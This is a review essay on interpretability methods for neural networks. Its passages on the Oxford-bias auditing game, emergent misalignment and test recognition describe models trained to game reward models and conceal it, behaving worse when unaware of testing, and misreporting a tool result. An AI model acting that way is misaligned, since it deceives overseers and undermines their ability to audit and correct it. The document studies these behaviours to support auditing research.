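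An ordinary probe on the whole activation was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected a probe that used only a few latents to cope better with those prompts, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But a probe on a single latent could not fit the training data, and one on about 20 latents did well on prompts like those it had trained on but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

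An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the dictionary is correct without one. But the ordinary probe would still be better for catching harmful requests.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents with classifiers built on the model's activations. They used 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tried scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, where a short list of meaningful latents might have helped. The classifiers built on latents did not do better in any of these settings. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall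 that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about steering with AxBench, a benchmark they released in 2025. They gave a model ordinary instructions while steering it to bring in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

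score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so an answer scores zero if it never mentions the bridge, or if it talks about the bridge but ignores the instruction. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked much better than steering with a latent, as did fine-tuning, which means training the model further on suitable examples.

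In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders, partly because it relied on poor labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. They instead matched latents to the tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept at most the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. In several forums, steering then scored about the same as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting.

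The comparison with LoRA favors the dictionary, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored clearly better on their concepts than on AxBench's, probably because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. They also selected concepts for which the dictionary had a good latent, which someone with a particular concept in mind can't do.

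The result is more interesting as evidence that labels based only on where a latent fires often correctly described what it does, at least for the best-matched latents. One filter selected latents likely to affect the output, but removing it made little difference.

### DeepMind changes course

The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its probing results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a broader change. The team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works and now preferred problems with a measurable result, which it calls proxy tasks. It regretted spending much of 2024 on improving how well autoencoders reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, because nobody could say what better reconstruction would make possible.

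In one of the post's examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction for test recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not provide a better direction, despite years of work on them. The team still considers them powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a data set when there is a specific thing to study.

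A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do. Surprising findings are also hard to measure, because a benchmark with a fixed list of concepts can't be used to credit a method for finding something that isn't on the list.

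### Headlines, old spellings and animal parts

In 2025, Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for open questions. They turn each text into an embedding and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They then select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks, and have a language model describe each one. The descriptions serve as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks, and the researchers test them on held-out texts.

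Peng, Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with topic models, which group words that occur together, and with asking language models to propose hypotheses. On real data sets, including headlines and speeches in the US Congress, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the alternatives. They report that human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. The autoencoder contributed something, since skipping it and selecting directly from the numbers in the embeddings gave worse results.

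These findings are about readers and politicians, and the language model is only the tool used to study them. They are only correlations, though an editor could test whether one is causal by comparing two versions of a headline.

Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig used a similar method to find texts on which one of two open language models predicted better than the other. The larger model was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical documents, such as "wood" for "would". Researchers would be unlikely to write a test for this in advance, but they can check it with only a handful of old texts.

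In 2025, Samuel Stevens and colleagues ran a more controlled test on images. They trained sparse autoencoders on a vision model's activations and checked whether the latents matched objects and parts that people had already outlined by hand. On ecological images, the latents picked out fine anatomical parts of animals, although the method had not used the outlines. This shows that the method can find real structure without labels, but biologists already knew about the parts, so it is rediscovery, much like recovering the known regulators of *E. coli*.

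The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain every result, because sparse autoencoders can lose their advantage in discovery too when researchers look hard for a simpler alternative. Finding faults in a data set is a discovery task, since nobody knows beforehand what the faults are. Latents helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, simpler methods did about as well.

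### The persona behind the bad advice

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a behavior they called emergent misalignment. The result surprised many researchers.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked its latents by how much their activity rose after this kind of training, then steered the model with the top-ranked ones. In ordinary text, the latent that stood out fired most on the words of morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

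The researchers did not need to guess that a persona was involved, though earlier work could have led them to. Betley's team had found that training on the same insecure code did little harm if the user in the examples asked for it for a security class, which suggested that the effect depended on the kind of character the code implied. The OpenAI team also knew which behaviour it wanted to explain and used that behaviour to rank the latents. In this respect its search resembles the gene-by-gene screens that Weinberg praised.

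### Auditing a model with a secret

An auditing game tests whether players can discover something about a model that the organisers already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models were said, for example, to score recipes higher if they included chocolate and to score answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

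Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to reveal it. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not identify the objective.

The three teams' success is weaker evidence for unsupervised discovery than it may seem. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents with sparse autoencoders. The agents could succeed when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, but failed when it did not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) suggests that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. The autoencoder would help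 an auditor less if those documents were missing or if the objective had not come from any particular document.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a different unsupervised method, the natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by reconstructing activations, but it represents them as a passage of English instead of a list of latents.

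The method needs two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error:

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors. The verbalizer can't, because its output is a series of discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes descriptions like the more successful ones more likely.

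The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that only they can decode, and in some early runs the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers used a warm start. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list the features a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. They then started the reinforcement learning, with a penalty to keep the verbalizer from changing too much.

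The warm start brings human concepts back into the search because the instructions to Opus 4.5 suggested kinds of features to consider, including grammar, genre, narrative momentum and logical dependence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases. The summaries' format also persisted through the later training.

Some of their figures suggest how much the warm start matters. The reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. On a test of whether the descriptions contained enough information to classify the text, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, so the descriptions already contained most of that information before this unsupervised stage began.

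However, the descriptions seem to work through their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which would be unlikely if the two copies were exchanging a code. English can evidently convey much of what is in an activation. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance could include properties that people have no words for, but it could also be noise or detail that didn't fit in the descriptions.

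### Why an English question got a Russian answer

The method's best discovery so far concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

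In each of the five conversations examined, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the reply and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed to be treating the user as someone whose first language was not English.

This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect faint signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

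The confirmation is strong because it came from outside the method, just as cultured cells confirmed the mutational signatures. An engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have suspected mismatched training data anyway. But the descriptions made the suspicion much more specific, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably point out that it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to the same finding with a supervised method.

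In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the answer as 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. The researchers checked this with circuit tracing, which showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the calculator's.

### Better odds, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the invented Oxford study, this time with an AI agent as the auditor. Neither the agent nor the autoencoders had access to the documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new method found the root cause in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even those with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the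 idea that connected them.

A method that fails at least 85% of the time could still be useful to an auditor who can run it often. But this one worked only with activations from just before the middle of the network. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Agents that could search the text containing the invented documents did well without the method, and adding it didn't help them. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, though they checked the new rules against their own judgement.

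It is also unclear where the verbalizer got its information. It started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained some information about the Oxford study. When it mentioned the study, it may have been decoding information in the activation, or the activation may only have triggered what was already stored in its parameters. One could test this by feeding it activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether it still mentioned the study. The difference is crucial for anyone who takes the description as an account of what the model was computing at that moment, though an auditor who only wants to uncover the objective can ignore it.

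### Descriptions that make things up

The verbalizer often confabulates, meaning it states plausible but false details. When describing a poem about a rabbit, it quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention.

Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although a better reconstruction might be expected to require more accurate descriptions.

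Researchers can catch a false quotation by reading the original text, but they have no text to check when a description says that the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions contained signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any, and on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations.

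Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these figures by changing things that ought to affect the model's suspicion. When they rewrote prompts from eleven tests to look more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case. It also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model toward or away from representing its situation as a test. These predictions could have failed, so the results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real. But they support comparisons between tests better than they support the percentages themselves, because a run counted as suspicious if any one of 50 sampled descriptions showed signs of suspicion, and sampling more descriptions would have raised the percentages.

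### Finding a hypothesis and explaining a behaviour

In most of these cases the search produced a hypothesis, which researchers then confirmed by looking at the training data, running an intervention or testing a fresh set of texts. Kell and Oliver described roughly this division of labour for biology. A method can be useful in this role even if it is often wrong, provided that its hypotheses are easy to check. It is harder to judge how good the methods are at producing hypotheses, because researchers tend to publish the ones that worked. HypotheSAEs and the auditing experiments are more informative about this than the single cases, since their results include the failures.

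The Russian replies are the closest to being fully explained. The faulty examples account for the behaviour, and retraining could test whether a model trained without them would stop switching languages in this way, as the explanation predicts. But the explanation depended on people who knew how such data sets are made. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, but they didn't mention translated prompts. They also can't show how the model combined its evidence, because a natural language autoencoder reads one activation at a time and doesn't describe the steps between activations.

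The persona latent explains emergent misalignment in Woodward's sense, because changing the latent changes the behaviour. It doesn't explain why training on insecure code strengthens a villainous persona, when the same training could in principle have taught the model only to write bad code. Explaining that would require a theory of what training tends to change.

The discoveries are also limited to familiar ideas, namely a villain, a Russian speaker and a biased reward model. The surprise was finding them active in a particular place. This limit arises partly because a language model has to put every latent or activation into words. A natural language autoencoder is therefore as likely as an automatic labeller to mislabel an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one.

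## Does starting from a theory work better?

Researchers can also work out what a network should contain and then look for it, instead of searching first and labelling what they find. Geneticists took this approach to depression, but they mostly picked the wrong candidate genes because their theories were too vague to single out a gene. Theories about neural networks can be far more precise when researchers generate the training data themselves or know exactly what the network has to calculate.

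### A fractal predicted in advance

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from computational mechanics, the study of what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. The paper applies this theory to hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

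Their smallest example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, are the three places in this cycle. An observer who sees only the digits can assign a probability to each state, and these three probabilities together are the belief state. Suppose the observer starts with one third for each and sees a 1. S₀ never emits a 1, S₁ always does, and S_R does half the time, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from S₁ as from S_R. The machine has since moved on a step, so it is now in S_R with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

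| Digits seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. Keeping the two cases apart is therefore useful even to a network that only has to predict the next digit. For recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward, this follows from a theorem. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues only hypothesized that the same holds for transformers.

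Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The machine above produces only a few points, but another, called Mess3, produces infinitely many. Mess3 has three states and three letters. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state, and then an 85% chance of emitting the most likely letter for the state it is now in. Each letter the observer sees shrinks the set of possible beliefs toward one corner of the triangle. Repeating this gives a fractal, a pattern made of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

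The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3's letters and used linear regression to look for the triangle in its activations, which were lists of 64 numbers. They found the fractal, and it grew sharper during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the regression put every point in the centre, so the fractal depended on the correct match between activations and beliefs.

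In another machine, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), and much less closely matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the researchers found this pattern only when they combined all the layers.

Someone reading a list of labelled latents would be unlikely to recognise this fractal. But the regression had to be trained on the correct beliefs, which only someone who knows how the machine works can calculate. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network used the beliefs they found.

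### Amending and extending the theory

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found the expected fractal at the end of a one-layer transformer but a different one halfway through, after the attention step. Correct belief updating goes through a text in order, with each update depending on the last. Attention handles all the earlier tokens at once and can only add up their separate contributions. The researchers therefore changed the equation:

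constrained belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

If the machine moves to each of the other two states with probability x, this equation implies that a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention weights fell at close to that rate. The researchers had not expected the odd fractal, so they were partly fitting their equation to a known result. But besides the fractal, the equation also matched the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds up.

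*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter test. It merged the outputs of five independent machines running side by side into a single token, one of 432, so that nothing in the token showed that it had five parts. A network that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each machine separately would need 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The two theories predicted that 135 and 10 dimensions, respectively, would capture 95% of the variation in the activations. In the trained network, it took 11. The prediction of 10 could easily have failed, and few predictions in interpretability are as specific.

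The directions for one machine's states overlap in this network because similar situations require similar predictions. Directions can therefore overlap even when a network has enough dimensions to separate them, whereas the superposition hypothesis attributes overlap to a lack of dimensions. Shai and colleagues think this undermines an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all features would be perpendicular if there were enough dimensions.

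Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the theory to agents that respond to each other. They replaced a transformer's belief about one agent and left its belief about the other unchanged. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although some processes resisted such edits. They also proved that any two sequences of events can be described as two agents interacting, so the evidence for such a description comes from the successful edits rather than from its fit.

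### From toy networks to language models

The networks discussed so far learned only from artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open language models sequences generated by 40 machines, most of them newly designed. After thousands of symbols, linear probes could read the correct beliefs from the models' activations, with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing one belief with another changed the models' predictions roughly as it should. However, the researchers had chosen machines whose output the models predicted well.

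Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 language models with several known prediction algorithms on 75 machines. No single algorithm matched the models in every case. A small transformer that they trained on one machine mostly applied a simple rule to the last few symbols.

This matters because recent symbols largely determine the belief, so a probe for beliefs could score well on a network that only stores recent symbols. The results of Balcells and colleagues don't fully rule this out. Their main model typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five symbols, though its activations seemed to contain more information than it used for its predictions.

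Nobody knows what hidden states English has, if any, so Levinson (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to propose some in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Levinson grouped the autoencoder's latents for Gemma-2-9B by direction and kept 13 groups whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape. If a group represents a belief, the position inside its shape should predict the next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test in some form, and none of three groups of randomly chosen latents did.

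Steering was less convincing. Random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most real groups did no better. The best candidate, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, scored 0.42. The flat triangle may also be too simple for language models, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes beliefs lying on curved surfaces.

### Two accounts of the same kind of network

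Researchers can also start from the mathematics of a task. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to do this on a clock with 113 hours. Numbers that wrap around fit naturally on a circle, so the researchers described the network's weights as a sum of waves. They found that the network relied on only a few frequencies. For each frequency w, it turned the numbers a and b into sines and cosines and combined them using a school formula:

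cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, two wrong answers would always score 0.998, but each frequency has a different pair of these near misses, so adding several waves makes the right answer stand out. This method would have been hard to see by looking at the neurons one at a time.

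Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another, because doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the wave account to such groups in 2023. Each shuffle a has a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network turns both shuffles into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

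trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They argue that the neurons sort shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place. If one shuffle does that and the next moves the card in third place to fifth, the first card ends up fifth. With enough facts of this kind, the network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

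The same evidence can fit both accounts. For example, every shuffle is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. The matrix account can represent even shuffles as +1 and odd ones as −1, which are matrices of size one, and combine shuffles by multiplying these numbers. The coset account can sort shuffles into an even class and an odd class, where combining two odd shuffles always gives an even one. Finding a neuron that tracks whether a shuffle is odd therefore doesn't establish which account is right.

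In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, compared the accounts using compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour. They tried to turn each explanation into a proof of the network's minimum accuracy that would take less work than checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Neither gave a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues then found structure connecting the matrices with the cosets, which both teams had missed. A proof based on this fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for many of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair.

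This case shows a limit of starting from a theory. The researchers knew the task's mathematics completely and the networks were tiny, but two careful teams gave accounts that were incompatible as stated. The mathematics gave them patterns to look for but did not determine how the network used those patterns.

### Looking for a workspace in Claude

A commercial language model does too many things for anyone to write down the mathematics of its task. Researchers at Anthropic instead borrowed global workspace theory from neuroscience. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

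Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers looked for representations that the model was ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change to an activation h would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. It then averages these effects over a thousand texts:

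J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying J by the table the model uses to choose its output gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over texts matters because a single text would mix the model's general readiness to say "spider" with whatever that text required. The "J-space" part of an activation is the part that a small number of token directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

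If the J-space is a workspace, the model should be able to report its contents, change them on request, use them in silent reasoning and apply them to many different tasks. Routine processing should not need those contents. In one test, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of two-step questions.

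The evidence that many processes can use the same representation is weaker. If they can, swapping France for China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across all the concepts and questions tested, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

The contrast with routine processing was clearer. After reading a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

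Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part, which accounts for about 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. Finding such a small but influential part is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, which could easily neglect it because its training favours whatever accounts for the most variance.

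Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice exam questions and finding an answer in a given text. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero when they did this over the widest range of layers, and translation, summaries and sonnets also became much worse. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to track internally.

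### How much came from the theory?

The theory influenced what the researchers looked for. The paper credits Gurnee and Jack Lindsey with the Jacobian lens and the idea of connecting it to conscious access. It credits Lindsey and Nicholas Sofroniew with proposing the experiments on workspace theory. But the calculation doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. It improves on the logit lens, an older way of reading words from a model's middle layers. The researchers selected the directions only for reportability and were surprised to find the other properties. Those properties are therefore better evidence for a workspace than reportability, which is weak evidence because the method selected for it.

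The match between the J-space and workspace theory was partly made after the fact. The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of where it ends "somewhat post-hoc". A bigger problem is that they can't say in advance which tasks are automatic for a language model. They suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then the prediction that automatic tasks don't need it could never fail. Performance held up on multiple-choice exam questions when the J-space was removed, but not on ordinary trivia questions, which isn't how most people would divide automatic tasks from deliberate ones.

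Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, suggested some of the better tests. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they comment on the Anthropic work and mark which results came after their first draft. They had objected that nobody had shown "ignition", which in people means that a faint stimulus tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade away.

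Anthropic's researchers then blended the inputs for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply between the two countries. The experiment could have produced evidence against the theory. However, Gurnee and colleagues note that other researchers had already found such sharp boundaries in middle layers, so the boundaries may have little to do with a workspace.

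The workspace should also have a small capacity. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that about 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. In further tests with long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at once. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 words were present, including ones the model had not reached yet. Both teams now say that the J-space holds many words but few separate ideas. That is plausible, but they changed what they were counting after the first count came out too high.

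Dehaene and Naccache think the parallel holds for reportability, limited capacity, broad connections across the network and the division between flexible and automatic processing. It fails in other respects. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active, whereas a transformer passes information forward once for each token. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They call the finding a landmark, though they have an interest in the theory's success. Gurnee and colleagues note that several of the results also fit rival theories of consciousness.

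The most original prediction was that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, teaching it what to say when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone stopped it mid-task. In uninterrupted tasks, its score for dishonesty about its own work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics raised it to 0.22. On a second test, which involved instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar removal raised it only to 0.23. The link between speech and silent reasoning therefore seems real, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

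### The costs of knowing what to look for

In a theory-led search, researchers find only what they can name. The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not appear at all. Researchers had a similar problem when they first looked for the wrong directions in the Othello network. Unsupervised searches can avoid this problem until someone has to label the results.

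Probes can also succeed on information that the model doesn't use. Dai and colleagues found information about prediction algorithms in early layers that later layers bypassed. In the Spanish example, the lens showed "Spanish" even while the model was continuing the passage, although swapping the word had no effect on that task. Another risk is overfitting. Balcells and colleagues fitted each probe to 1,000 tokens, with up to 4,096 numbers per token. When there are more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so only its score on new tokens is informative. They reported that score and used shuffled labels as a control.

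Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a particular danger when starting from a theory. A researcher who probes for beliefs and gets a high score has little reason to check whether recent symbols would have scored just as well. Researchers can guard against this by giving a rival explanation the same test, as Wu and colleagues did, or by including a random baseline, as Levinson did. A catalogue of features made without the theory can also reveal what the theory left out, as one did for Haiku's addition circuit.

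Good theories also exist for very few tasks. Even for a board game, representing the beliefs in Shai and colleagues' original theory would take more dimensions than the network has. The network would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify how.

### The case for a general theory

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that researchers will eventually need fewer separate theories, because a general theory of training, comparable to mechanics in physics, is already taking shape. The evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, laws that relate a model's error to its size and training data, and patterns that recur in very different networks. According to the paper, the theory would mostly predict broad averages, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

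The paper gives interpretability a supporting but important role. Researchers who study trained networks can find regularities that a theory of training should explain, and they could then use the theory to define more precisely what they are looking for. This division of labour seems reasonable, provided that the regularities come from the networks and not from the dictionaries. The atomic theory of features is a step in this direction, but it describes how features are stored, not why training produces them.

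A theory of averages may never identify the circuit a particular model uses to write French, so researchers would still have to examine individual models. Belief geometry shows how a theory could be more specific. It uses the structure of the training data to predict the shape and number of dimensions of what a network learns. To make the same kind of prediction for a model trained on English, researchers would first need a good guess about the hidden states behind English text. Groups of latents like Levinson's are one possible source.
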